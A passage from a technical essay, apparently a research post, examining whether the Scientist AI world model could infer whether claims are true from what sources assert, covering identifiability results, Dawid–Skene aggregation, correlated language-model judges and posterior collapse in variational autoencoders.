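The theorem also assumes that the latent variables are independent, but truth and assertion are dependent, since otherwise an assertion would not be evidence. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent variables but did not prove one. The textbook models above show that dependence alone does not settle which variable is the truth, since truth and textbooks are strongly dependent in both.

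Finally, the theorem treats all the factors as hidden, but anyone can check whether a source said x. This fixes the meaning of the assertion variable, so relabelling cannot change it. The two variables that could be confused are truth and general opinion, which are both hidden.

The theorem covers arbitrary ways of generating data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that it therefore ignores any structure real data may have, which could lead some models to the right solution. So the theorem does not show that a truth variable is impossible to learn, but it does give us a reason to ask which assumption would make that possible when someone expects a model to learn one.

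Mathematicians can prove positive results for discrete variables. Zhang and colleagues assume that the latent variables are yes-or-no, that each affects at least three observations, and that the observations are independent given the latent variables. Three such variables have eight joint states, which can be relabelled in 40,320 ways. The proof first shows that, except at exceptional parameter values, these relabellings are the only ambiguity left. It then assumes that no latent variable affects only a subset of the observations that another affects, which leaves the 48 ways to flip individual variables and exchange their names. The assumption about direction removes the flips, leaving the six ways to exchange names.

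Those six are the ways of assigning three names to three variables. If the latent variables were truth and textbooks, there would be two ways, and one of them would give the name "truth" to the textbook variable. So even with this theorem, which needs no labels and no experiments, we could separate the two variables but not tell which one is truth.

The proof's conditions are also hard to meet here. If the truth affects what people write only through the textbooks, no observation depends on it directly, and the proof does not apply. The proof requires some records that depend on whether x is true and not on what the textbooks contain. Instrument readings are the clearest example, which is one reason the Scientist AI design reserves a place for verified facts.

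### How side information helps

Another way to obtain identifiability is to observe an extra variable for each data point. In *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) proposed a general framework in which this variable can be a time index, the history of a series or any other available information. Khemakhem and colleagues applied the idea to variational autoencoders.

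The theorem assumes that the latent variables are independent once the auxiliary variable u is known, that their distribution changes with u, and that the function from latent variables to data stays the same and never maps two latent states to the same data point. The distribution must also change in enough different ways, which for n latent variables with k adjustable parameters each requires at least nk + 1 suitable values of u. Two variables with one parameter each therefore need three values. The data then determine the latent variables up to a linear transformation and a rescaling of each one. Under mild further conditions, only their order and scales remain undetermined.

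This rules out the rotation because a rotation that preserves one distribution will usually change another. Suppose two variables each have variance 1 in one period, and the first has variance 4 in the next. After a 45-degree rotation, the new variables are independent in the first period, but in the second they have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, which is inconsistent with the model. In a simulation with five latent variables and 40 periods, the method recovered variables whose average correlation with the true ones was above 0.95. Three methods that did not use the period failed to recover the true variables.

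However, whether a source asserts a claim is a discrete observation, and the theory is weaker for discrete data. The published version of the paper claimed that the theorem extends to discrete observations, but Khemakhem and colleagues later found an error in the proof and withdrew the claim, though they noted that their experiments still suggested identifiability. Hyttinen, Barin-Pacela and Hyvärinen (2021), in *Binary Independent Component Analysis*, then proved that one model of binary data is not identifiable from a small number of observed variables, even if the latent variables change over time. Their experiments suggested that the model becomes identifiable with more observed variables.

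Much of the later work belongs to causal representation learning, which looks for latent variables and the causal relations among them. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) reports that researchers have obtained identifiability from experiments, time sequences, pairs of observations before and after a change, several views of the same object, and shifts between data sets. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) proves for one class of models that the number of environments only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of latent variables, even if nobody knows which variables each environment changes. The variables are again unique only up to scale and the order of their labels.

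### Whether source, date and venue could serve

In Scientist AI's contextualized data, every communication act comes with its source, venue and time, so side information is plentiful. The running example shows how it could help. Let p be the share of true claims in some batch of text, and let a and b be the rates at which sources assert true and false claims. With two independent sources,

P(one asserts) = b + p(a − b) and P(both assert) = b² + p(a² − b²).

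Eliminating p gives

P(both assert) = (a + b) · P(one asserts) − ab.

A single batch gives only one point on this line, which isn't enough to determine the line. If 60% of the claims in a second batch are true and people's habits are the same, the two points are (0.52, 0.304) and (0.64, 0.448). The line through them has slope 1.2 and intercept −0.32, so a + b = 1.2 and ab = 0.32, and the two rates must be 0.8 and 0.4. The equations still don't determine which rate belongs to the true claims.

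The calculation requires that the batches differ in how many claims are true while people's reporting habits stay the same. Grouping by date meets this condition for claims such as "It is raining in Montreal", because their truth changes from day to day while people report rain in much the same way. For most scientific claims, the truth stays the same and what people report changes. Bacteria caused ulcers in both 1950 and 2000, for example, but more people said so in 2000.

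Suppose the share of true claims stays at 30%, but people become more talkative and now assert 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones. The second point is then (0.69, 0.495). The same calculation now gives assertion rates of about 0.75 for true claims and 0.37 for false ones, and the estimated share of true claims rises from 39% to 84%, even though only what people say has changed. With only two sources, the fit is perfect. A third source would eventually reveal the mistake, because all three would assert a claim in the second batch with probability 0.370, while the fitted model predicts 0.363.

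Results in the research literature depend on the same condition. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) requires the mechanisms among the latent variables to change enough between environments while the function that produces the data stays fixed. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning with Observable Sources as Auxiliaries*, Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) explain that the usual proof compares two environments and cancels the terms from the shared function, but if the auxiliary variable alters that function, they no longer cancel. They recover the result by requiring the function to preserve volume, a condition with no obvious counterpart for yes-or-no claims.

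Source and venue mostly change how assertions depend on the truth, a function that the identifiability proofs assume is constant. A medical journal and a gossip site, for example, treat true and false claims differently. Bengio and colleagues want the metadata so that the system can weight sources by their reliability, which is a good use of it but does not keep the function constant. Venues also differ in which claims they discuss, so the function and the mix of claims would often change together. It is more promising to treat different sources as several views of one claim, because a claim about the world is equally true whoever makes it.

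Changes in public opinion could make the problem worse. Textbooks differ between decades and countries, so a variable for textbook content would vary with date and place in the way the proofs require. This side information might therefore make general opinion easier to identify than truth.

In *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains*, Garg, Stettler and colleagues (2026) inferred discrete latent variables from the World Values Survey, treating countries as environments and assuming that people with the same values of these variables answer the same way everywhere. They found variables corresponding to economic hardship, demographics and cultural conservatism, and in a survey of Americans they found mainly a single partisan divide. These results are sensible for surveys about values and politics. But a partisan divide is also a shared cause of what people assert about facts,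 so a method that looks for shared causes would find it there too.

Garg and colleagues needed a separate procedure to work out what their variables meant. Moran and Aragam point out that a latent variable can be identifiable without corresponding to a meaningful concept, and that researchers often use labels or other outside information to establish the connection. In Scientist AI, the variables' names come from language. Bengio and colleagues accept that the data will not distinguish all causal models, and give the harmless example of whether a mass in kilograms determines the mass in pounds or the reverse. They require the data to reveal, in the limit, everything that observable variables could reveal about the causal model. This does not guarantee that the observable variables determine whether x is true.

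Where an ambiguity remains, Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to express it as uncertainty instead of settling on one reading. If the two textbook models were equally plausible at the start, the Predictor would average 0.75 and 0.25 and answer 0.50, no matter how many sources assert x. If the prior favoured one of them, no number of assertions would correct it. Bengio and colleagues rely on a prior that favours short descriptions, so the Predictor's answer depends heavily on whether the shortest account of what people say is one in which "x is true" means that x is true.

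## What is known from inferring true labels from unreliable annotators

Statisticians have long had a method for inferring the truth from unreliable reports. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* to estimate how often the people who contribute to a patient record make mistakes, even when nobody knows the patient's true response. Researchers have since used it to combine the results of diagnostic tests and the labels given by crowd workers and language models. In each case, several annotators judge the same items, much as several sources might assert the same claim.

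### The Dawid–Skene model

For yes-or-no claims, the model has a prior probability that a claim is true and two rates for each source: how often it asserts true claims and how often it asserts false ones. It assumes that the sources' reports are independent given whether the claim is true.

If we knew which claims were true, we could count each source's errors. If we knew the error rates, we could infer which claims were true by Bayes' rule. We know neither, so the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm alternates between them:

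1. Give each claim a rough starting probability, such as the share of sources that assert it.
2. In the M-step, treat these probabilities as fractional counts of true and false claims, and calculate the prior and each source's two rates from them.
3. In the E-step, use the prior and the rates to calculate a new probability for each claim.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Here are three sources and four claims:

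| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 | asserts | asserts | asserts | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| Claim 2 | asserts | asserts | – | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.997 |
| Claim 3 | – | – | asserts | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.003 |
| Claim 4 | – | – | – | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

The starting probabilities add up to two true claims and two false ones, so the first M-step sets the prior to 0.50. Sources 1 and 2 both assert claims 1 and 2, which count as 1.67 true claims and 0.33 false ones. Each of these sources therefore asserts true claims at a rate of 1.67/2 = 0.83 and false claims at a rate of 0.33/2 = 0.17. Source 3 asserts claims 1 and 3, so its rates are 0.67 and 0.33.

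The E-step for claim 2 then compares two products:

- if true: 0.50 × 0.83 × 0.83 × 0.33 = 0.116
- if false: 0.50 × 0.17 × 0.17 × 0.67 = 0.009

The new probability is 0.116 / (0.116 + 0.009) = 0.93, up from 0.67. Source 3's silence now counts for less because source 3 disagreed with the others half the time. With more rounds, the algorithm estimates that sources 1 and 2 are always right and that source 3 is no more accurate than chance.

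Four claims are far too few to justify that conclusion. The method estimates each source's error rates from the same reports it uses to infer which claims are true, so it needs many claims per source. *AGORA* (2026), which combines scores from language models acting as judges, reports that Dawid–Skene needs several times as many items as its own method to reach the same accuracy, even when the assumptions of both hold.

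### Why three annotators can be enough

With three sources of unequal reliability, there are seven unknowns: the prior and two rates per source. The sources can answer a claim in eight patterns, whose frequencies add up to 1, so unlimited data would supply seven independent quantities. With two sources, there are five unknowns but only three independent quantities.

Having as many observable quantities as unknowns does not guarantee a unique solution. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, mention a model with three hidden classes and four yes-or-no observations. It has 14 unknowns and 15 observable quantities, but infinitely many settings of the unknowns produce the same data. Instead of counting, they rely on a theorem by Joseph Kruskal. For two classes, it guarantees a unique solution, up to swapping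 the labels, if both classes occur and each of the three sources asserts true and false claims at different rates. In the example above, we chose between the two labelings by starting EM from the share of sources that assert each claim, which assumes that annotators are mostly better than chance. Starting from the opposite probabilities would have led EM to the same solution with the labels swapped.

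Allman and colleagues extend the result to more hidden classes. With r classes, 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 yes-or-no sources are enough, except at a negligible set of parameter values. Claims fall into four classes, depending on whether they are true and whether they match the textbooks, so five sources would normally be enough. But the textbook models in the previous section are among the exceptions, because people in those models assert true and false textbook claims at the same rate.

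Walter and Irwig, writing about measurement error in epidemiology, warn that assuming a senior clinician is always right gives biased error rates for everyone else. In the running example, treating one source as the standard would make a second source's rates appear to be 58% and 45% instead of 80% and 40%.

### Popular misconceptions

Majority vote fails when most people believe something false. Suppose sources assert a claim 80% of the time if it is true and 60% of the time if it is false. With enough sources, the majority asserts the claim in both cases, so the vote can't distinguish true claims from false ones.

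If sources assert a claim 80% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false, a model given these rates can still infer whether the claim is true. Each source that asserts the claim multiplies the odds that it is true by 0.8/0.6 = 1.33, and each source that doesn't multiplies them by 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. These effects balance when about 71% of sources assert the claim. If 65 out of 100 independent sources assert it and the prior is 0.30, the probability that it is true is below 0.002, despite the clear majority. With few sources, the evidence is weak. Three unanimous assertions raise the probability only from 0.30 to 0.50.

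The rates at which sources assert true and false claims are hard to estimate. If all false claims were equally popular, Dawid–Skene could learn from the pattern of agreement that 80% of sources assert a given true claim and 60% assert a given false one. In reality, most false claims have few believers and a few have many. If a model had learned a rate of 10% from ordinary falsehoods, a misconception with 60% support would look more like a true claim than a false one. After 100 sources, the model would be almost certain that the misconception was true, whereas majority vote would reach the same conclusion with less confidence.

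Some methods give each item a difficulty score, but greater difficulty usually lowers a good annotator's accuracy toward chance, while popular misconceptions lower it below chance. A model could instead include a third class for misconceptions. The data would then show a group of claims that 60% of annotators support, but someone would still have to decide that those claims are false.

### Asking people what others will say

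Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, get the missing information from the respondents by asking each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. They then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which they call the "surprisingly popular" answer.

In the example with rates 0.8 and 0.6, suppose people know the rates and the prior of 0.30 but not whether the claim is true. Each person weighs the two possibilities and predicts a level of support between 60% and 80%. The average prediction is about 66% if the claim is false and 67% if it is true. Actual support is below the prediction if the claim is false (60%) and above it if the claim is true (80%), so a researcher can tell which is the case by comparing the two, without knowing the rates.

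Asking people how confident they are would not be enough to identify the right answer. Prelec and colleagues prove this with two questions on which two-thirds of people vote yes, the yes voters are all 67% confident and the no voters are all 83% confident. The right answer is no to the first question and yes to the second. In their model, people's predictions of the vote do differ, averaging 81% yes on the first question and 42% on the second.

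They tested the method on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote overall, 48% fewer on state capitals and 14% fewer on general knowledge. The art questions show why it can help. Even professionals hesitate to call an unfamiliar work expensive, because few works are. For a $100,000 work, a typical professional had a 30% chance of putting it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Each panel member had already allowed for the rarity of expensive art, so the majority vote counted that same knowledge many times.

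Later tests on predictions gave much less impressive results. In the corrigendum to *Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games*, Lee, Danileiko and Vi corrected a coding error and found that the method picked 170 of 256 American football winners, slightly fewer than the most common prediction did. In *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) reported preregistered tests on football games and the 2018 US elections. Among all the students in the football study, the method was right 51.4% of the time, against 53.9% for majority vote. Among those who did best on a football quiz, it was right 60.2% of the time, against 59.0%, a difference of two or three games. The results for the elections were similar: the method was right 80.0% of the time, against 79.1%, in the full sample, and 82.7%,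 against 79.6%, among people who did well on a political quiz.

I would expect this difference between capitals and football, because the method needs a minority who know the answer and also know that most people don't. Few people have private knowledge about next Sunday's game.

Web pages rarely include a prediction of what other people would say, although phrases such as "contrary to popular belief" contain one. A world model could learn that a claim introduced this way is more likely to be true than its popularity suggests. It would have to learn this from how often such claims are true, and conspiracy theorists also use these phrases.

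### Noise-transition matrices in deep learning

Dawid–Skene learns nothing from what a claim is about. Deep learning researchers often have one noisy label per example instead of several, and they rely on a network to find what similar examples have in common. They describe the labelling errors with a noise-transition matrix, which gives the probability of each recorded label for each true one. For the running example, the matrix is:

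| | Source asserts x | Source does not |
|---|---|---|
| x is true | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| x is false | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The network outputs t, its probability that the claim is true. The training procedure converts t into a prediction of the recorded label,

P(A=1) = 0.8t + 0.4(1 − t),

and adjusts the network's weights by comparing this prediction with what the source did. If the source asserts 52% of claims of a certain kind, the best value is t = 0.30. A network trained directly on the assertions would have learned 0.52. Scientist AI's Requirement 4.6 has much the same structure, since the Predictor has to put a probability on "x is true" and use it to predict the assertion.

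Errors in the matrix lead to errors in the result. If we wrongly believed that the source asserts 20% of false claims, when it actually asserts 40%, the best value of t would be 0.53. A common way to estimate the matrix is to find examples that almost certainly belong to one class and see how annotators labelled them.

Using a single matrix also means assuming that every false claim is asserted by the same share of sources. Under the matrix above, a falsehood that 80% of sources assert gets t = 1. Researchers have tried matrices that vary from example to example, which is more realistic. But a matrix that can vary without limit fits the labels equally well for almost any t, so they have to restrict how it varies, and the network can't learn the right restriction from the noisy labels alone.

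### Copied errors on the web

In the four-claim example, sources 1 and 2 agreed on everything, and EM estimated that both had an error rate of zero. They would also agree on everything if source 2 had copied source 1. The Dawid–Skene model can't represent copying, so it attributes all agreement between sources to the true labels.

Database researchers met this problem when combining conflicting facts from websites, a task they call truth discovery. For *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2015), Li, Dong and colleagues collected data in 2011 on 1,000 stocks from 55 websites and on 1,200 flights from 38 websites. The average accuracy was 86% for the stock sites and 80% for the flight sites, although the researchers had chosen these subjects because they expected the data to be clean. Sixteen of the flight sites belonged to five groups that shared data, and one group of four sites had an accuracy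 of 53%.

Li and colleagues found that, for flight data, choosing the value that the most sites gave was right 86.4% of the time. Keeping only one site from each group that shared copied data raised this to 92.7%. When 50–60% of the sites gave the same value, it was correct only half the time.

| Method | Stocks | Flights |
|---|---|---|
| Most common value | 0.908 | 0.864 |
| Most common value, copiers removed | 0.923 | 0.927 |
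| TruthFinder, which estimates each site's reliability | 0.911 | 0.793 |
| TruthFinder, given each site's measured accuracy | 0.923 | 0.957 |
| AccuCopy, which also tries to detect copying | 0.892 | 0.943 |
| AccuCopy, given accuracies and known copiers | 0.958 | 0.960 |

TruthFinder did worse than a simple vote on flight data because sites that copied wrong times outvoted the others and so appeared reliable, while sites with the right times appeared unreliable. It did very well when given the sites' real accuracies, so weighting sources by reliability was sound, but agreement between sites was a bad way to estimate that reliability.

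AccuCopy detects copying between sites by looking for shared errors, since independent sites will often share a correct value but should rarely share a wrong one. This worked for flight data. For stock data, it treated numbers very close to the truth as shared errors, falsely detected copying, and did worse than simple voting.

The flight results are better evidence than the stock results. Li and colleagues checked flights against the airlines' own websites, but they checked stocks against a vote among five popular finance sites, so the stock results partly measure agreement with a consensus.

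### Language models as correlated annotators

Many developers now ask several language models the same question and combine the answers. Because these models can share training data and even weights, they are a good test of what happens when annotators make the same mistakes.

Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, put 160 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, to 13 agents built from five small open models. Six agents used the same weak model and were right 43–49% of the time, while four used a stronger one and were right 76–83% of the time. Majority vote scored 0.624 and Dawid–Skene 0.500. Dawid–Skene's answers matched the most common answer of the six weak agents on 98.8% of questions, and its reliability estimates tended to rank the agents in the wrong order. On simulated agents that erred independently, the same Dawid–Skene program scored 0.992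 and majority vote 0.978, so its poor result on the real agents was due to their correlated errors.

Adding annotators doesn't necessarily help. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves this with judges who each say yes half the time, whatever the right answer is, but who strongly agree with one another only when the right answer is yes. No single vote is informative, so the posterior of a method that assumes independence stays at the prior. This is disuse caused by a false assumption in the world model. With a prior of 0.30, the method is wrong on 30% of items however many judges vote. A method that uses how lopsided the vote is, in either direction, makes almost no errors once there are many judges. In a second theorem, every judge is better than chance, but the method that assumes independence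 still gets a constant fraction of items wrong.

These judges are a mathematical construction, but real ones also share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how strongly the errors of ten language-model judges correlate and converted the average correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Ten judges with an error correlation of ρ = 0.21 are worth about 3.5 independent judges. More accurate judges were not more independent. Three leading models from different companies were 91–93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Together they were worth 1.4 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues caution that this number measures lost information and does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote. These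 three models had the most accurate majority vote of any group compared on that data set.

Researchers have proposed several corrections:

- Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, show that the surprisingly popular rule does no better than majority vote in their model of language-model agents. They attribute this to weaker systematic biases than in human crowds, and propose an inverse version of the rule that uses how often the models agree.
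- *CARE* (2026) adds hidden variables for influences that the judges share, such as a liking for long answers, and reports better results than majority vote.
- Berti-Equille's own method divides each agent's vote by the size of its group, so that all agents built from one model count as about one vote. It scored 0.716 on MMLU.

None of the methods for combining answers in Berti-Equille's comparison solved the problem of popular misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose wrong options include such misconceptions, no method did significantly better than majority vote. Majority vote scored 0.650, CARE 0.683, Berti-Equille's method 0.586, and the inverse rule 0.526.

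Discounting a group can also reduce accuracy, because the group may be right. Berti-Equille tested 2,852 smaller pools of agents on four benchmarks. On MMLU, the discount beat majority vote in 98% of the random pools whose largest group was not the most accurate, but lost to it in 84% of those whose largest group was the most accurate. Neither of the two statistics Berti-Equille tried could distinguish these cases without an answer key. Across all benchmarks, they did hardly better than chance.

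### How far the precedent reaches for web text

Some claims on the web nearly meet the conditions under which Dawid–Skene works. For example, many people in Montreal report rain because they saw it, and they rarely copy one another. For such claims, Dawid–Skene's success is strong evidence that a system without an answer key can infer the truth from testimony while estimating who is reliable.

People who write about history, medicine or politics learned most of their claims from other writers, so a system needs to know where each assertion came from. Berti-Equille tested this by adding artificial agents that all gave the same wrong answer to a set of science questions. With majority vote, accuracy fell sharply once these agents were the majority. Grouping agents by their known origin kept accuracy at about 0.86 however many artificial agents were added. When their origin was hidden, grouping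 them by how often they agreed kept it at about 0.72. Looking for shared errors gave only 0.46, because the method judged errors against its own current answers, which the artificial agents had already determined.

This is a good reason for Scientist AI to record the source, venue and time of every communication act. Such a record would show who made a claim, but usually not where that person got it. The world model would have to infer copying from dates, wording and shared mistakes, and the false alarms on the stock data show that such inferences can be wrong.

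People can also share an error without copying one another, for example because they had the same schooling. If the errors of web authors on some topic had an average correlation of 0.2, a million authors would be equivalent to only five independent ones by the formula of Hossain and colleagues. More text from the same population would not raise that number. Similarly, *AGORA* acknowledges that a method that learns only from language-model judges inherits whatever biases they all share.

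A few questions with known answers helped more than any of these corrections. Using 20 such questions, Berti-Equille could pick out a single agent that scored 0.805 on MMLU, compared with 0.711 for the method that discounts groups without using labels.

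## Posterior collapse: when a model ignores its latent variable

The Dawid–Skene model has to use its truth variable, because nothing else in the model connects one source's report with another's. A neural network that predicts text can connect them directly, by basing its prediction of the second report partly on the text of the first. If such a network also has a latent variable, training may leave that variable unused. Researchers have studied this for a decade as posterior collapse, mostly in variational autoencoders.

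### The variational autoencoder and its training bound

A variational autoencoder (VAE) trains two networks together. The inference network reads a text w and outputs a distribution Q(z | w) over a latent variable z. The decoder takes a value of z drawn from that distribution and predicts the text. Ideally, training would raise the probability of the text itself, but calculating that probability means summing over every value of z. Training therefore raises a quantity that can never exceed it, the variational bound:

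log P(w) ≥ E_Q[log P(w | z)] − KL(Q(z | w) ‖ P(z)).

The reconstruction term, E_Q[log P(w | z)], measures how well the decoder predicts the text given z. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) term measures how far the inference network's output is from the prior. It is zero when the two are equal, and it penalizes the information that z contains about the text. The bound falls short of log P(w) by the KL divergence between the network's output and the true posterior, so it equals log P(w) when inference is perfect.

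In the running example, let the text be one assertion of x and let the latent variable be T. Suppose the decoder already has the right rates, 0.8 and 0.4. In bits, the terms are:

| Inference network's output for "x is true" | Reconstruction | KL charge | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 (right answer) | −0.86 | 0.08 | −0.94 |
| 0.58 (consensus substitution) | −0.74 | 0.25 | −0.99 |
| 0.30 (disuse) | −1.02 | 0.00 | −1.02 |
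| 1.00 (copying) | −0.32 | 1.74 | −2.06 |

Copying gives the best reconstruction but has the largest penalty. The correct posterior gives the best bound, which equals the exact log-probability of the assertion, log₂ 0.52.

But training also changes the decoder. If the decoder ignores the truth variable, the reconstruction term is −0.94, the KL term is zero and the bound is again −0.94, so training on a single assertion doesn't favor the model that uses the variable.

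### The first sentence models

Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues ran into the problem when they built a VAE for sentences (*Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, 2015). They wanted the latent variable to represent global properties such as topic and style. Their decoder predicted each word from the latent variable and the preceding words. In all but a few training runs, the KL term fell to zero and the model became an ordinary language model.

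They tried two remedies. KL annealing sets the weight of the KL term to zero at the start of training and gradually raises it to 1, so that at first the model isn't penalized for storing information in the latent variable. Word dropout hides some of the preceding words from the decoder. The table gives their results on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, as the loss per test sentence in nats (lower is better).

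| | Ordinary language model | VAE | KL part of the VAE's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder sees preceding words | 100 | 101 | 2 |
| Decoder sees no preceding words | 135 | 125 | 15 |

The latent variable improved the predictions only when the decoder could not see the preceding words. The comparison slightly favours the language model, because the VAE's figures are upper bounds on its negative log-likelihood, and the true values may be lower. The networks were small by today's standards, but later work found the same pattern in larger ones.

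### The coding argument

An obvious explanation is that the decoder is too strong. *Variational Lossy Autoencoder* (Chen, Kingma and colleagues, 2016) made this precise by treating the model as a way to compress data. An event with probability P takes −log₂ P bits to send. Suppose a sender transmits the assertion in the running example by first sending a truth value drawn from the posterior, then the assertion given that value. This takes 1.94 bits on average. However, the sender can use the random choice of truth value to carry part of another message, which recovers 1.00 bits. The net total is 0.94 bits, the same as sending the assertion directly.

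Even with perfect inference, a two-part code is only as short as a direct one, and every error in the inference network makes it longer. Chen and colleagues conclude that a decoder strong enough to predict the data alone should ignore the latent variable even at the best possible solution. They therefore reject the view that collapse is only a failure of optimization.

### What the truth variable is worth

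How much could a truth variable help to predict what people say? In the running example, knowing what one source said changes the probability that a second one asserts x from 0.52 to either 0.58 or 0.45. The average saving is the mutual information of the two assertions:

I(A₁; A₂) = Σ P(a₁, a₂) · log₂ [P(a₁, a₂) / (P(a₁) P(a₂))]
= 0.0514 + 0.0518 − 0.0901 ≈ 0.013 bits.

The terms come from the cases where both sources assert x, neither does, and only one does. Predicting an assertion without help takes 0.999 bits, so the reduction is slightly more than 1%. The reduction is about one part in 11,000 of the 100 nats (144 bits) that a whole sentence took in Bowman's experiment.

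A text predictor can get all of this saving without a truth variable. It only has to learn to predict 0.58 after an assertion and 0.45 otherwise. With many earlier sources, the saving approaches 0.103 bits, which is how much knowing the truth would save. A text predictor can approach that too by counting how many of the sources asserted x.

*The Free Transformer* (Fleuret, 2025) gives a similar example with a hidden coin flip and a series of noisy copies of it. A model without the latent variable can calculate the exact probability of the next copy from the number of heads so far, but it needs a much more complicated formula. Fleuret argues that such running estimates take up capacity and that a few wrong tokens can distort them. A latent variable could therefore be useful because it simplifies the calculation, even if it doesn't improve the predictions.

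If the decoder has no access to what the first source said, the truth variable does provide the gain of 0.013 bits. But the inference network has to be accurate, because estimates about five percentage points too high would cancel the whole gain.

### Other explanations

*Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (He, Spokoyny and colleagues, 2019) attributes collapse to the order in which the two networks learn. The researchers trained a VAE with a single latent number on artificial sequences and tracked 500 of them. At the start, neither the model's exact posterior nor the inference network's output depended on the data. The exact posterior then began to depend on the data, but the inference network's output did not, and the exact posterior fell back to the prior.

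The running example shows why an inference network that learns slowly can cause posterior collapse. Suppose the decoder has learned the right rates, 0.8 and 0.4, but the inference network still returns 0.30 for everything. The average loss for a pair of assertions is then 2.23 bits, compared with 2.00 for a decoder that ignores the truth variable. Until the inference network improves enough, training penalises the decoder for using the variable correctly.

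To prevent collapse, He and colleagues updated the inference network many times for each update of the decoder early in training. On questions and answers from Yahoo, an ordinary VAE had a KL term of zero and a loss of 329.0 nats per text. The extra updates raised the KL term to 5.6 and lowered the loss to 328.2, and adding annealing lowered the loss to 326.7. An ordinary language model had a loss of 328.0. The method prevented collapse without changing the model or the bound, but the latent variable improved predictions by less than half a percent.

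In *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) studied a VAE with linear networks, which is equivalent to probabilistic principal component analysis, a classical statistical method. They proved that the likelihood itself, log P(w), can have local maxima where some latent variables go unused, and that the variational bound adds no other local maxima. This happens when the amount of random noise the model assumes in the data is fixed too high, so that the model treats real patterns as noise.

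Their experiments with nonlinear networks on handwritten digits agreed. When they fixed the noise variance at 10, about 90% of the latent variables collapsed, compared with 27% at 1 and 3% at 0.1. Letting the model learn the variance helped, but 74% still collapsed when the variance started at 10. *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) likewise traces collapse to the point where the solution that ignores the latent variables becomes stable.

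For testimony, the noise is the unreliability of sources. If sources assert true claims at rate a and false ones at rate b, two of them will both assert a claim more often than chance by 0.21(a − b)². The slope of this expression is zero at a = b, so if a world model starts with a = b, meaning that truth has no effect on what people say, training gives it almost no push away from there.

Wang and colleagues attribute collapse to the model itself and give an example in which it can occur even at the global optimum. They fit a flexible model, with a latent variable for the cluster, to data from two well-separated clusters. In one best fit, each value of the variable stands for one cluster. In another, both values produce the whole mixture, so the variable means nothing. Both fits have the same likelihood.

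These explanations are compatible. A strong decoder is neither necessary nor sufficient for collapse, since Lucas et al. observed collapse in linear models and He et al. avoided it with a strong decoder. The most plausible combined account is that a strong decoder makes the solutions with and without the latent variable almost equally good, so small factors, such as the starting point and how quickly the inference network learns, determine which one training reaches. Researchers are still proposing new explanations. For example, *λ-VAE* (2026) traces collapse to how unevenly the latent dimensions vary.

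### Latent variables in recent language models

Posterior collapse is worse when the latent variable is added to an already trained language model. Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, tried to add one that represents the strategy a model uses to solve a problem, such as which sorting algorithm it follows. The original model already predicts its own answers without the variable, so ignoring the variable is optimal under the usual bound. It is also close to where training starts.

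They tested this on six kinds of artificial task, using models from the Qwen2.5 family. Simple classifiers could predict the strategy from the original model's internal state, but the latent variable trained with the usual bound did not capture it. They then changed the objective to give more weight to tokens that were hard for the original model to predict, since strategies tend to diverge at those tokens. The new latent variable did capture the strategy, and the models still produced valid solutions.

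However, the same values of the variable could stand for different strategies in different kinds of task. A truth variable with this defect might track the truth about the weather but general opinion about medicine. Their objective might also do little for a truth variable, because it concentrates on what the original model can't predict, and a model given the earlier assertions already has the 0.013 bits. This matters for LawZero's idea of continuing to train an existing language model.

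A similar collapse occurs in latent reasoning, in which a language model replaces some or all of its written intermediate steps with internal vectors. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes one such system, Coconut, which feeds its hidden state back in as the next input. Training gradually replaces written steps with these hidden states. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) found that Coconut's vectors for different problems became nearly identical after two steps. The vectors stop carrying information about the problem, as in posterior collapse, but this is not posterior collapse in the strict sense because Coconut has no prior for them to return to.

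Two other approaches change how the model infers its latent variables. *Inference-Time Rethinking with Latent Thought Vectors for Math Reasoning* (2026) reports avoiding collapse by fitting a separate posterior to each text in 16 quick steps, though this is slower than amortized inference. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats the written reasoning as the latent variable, which is closer to Scientist AI, whose latent variables are also sentences.

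### What the usual measures would miss

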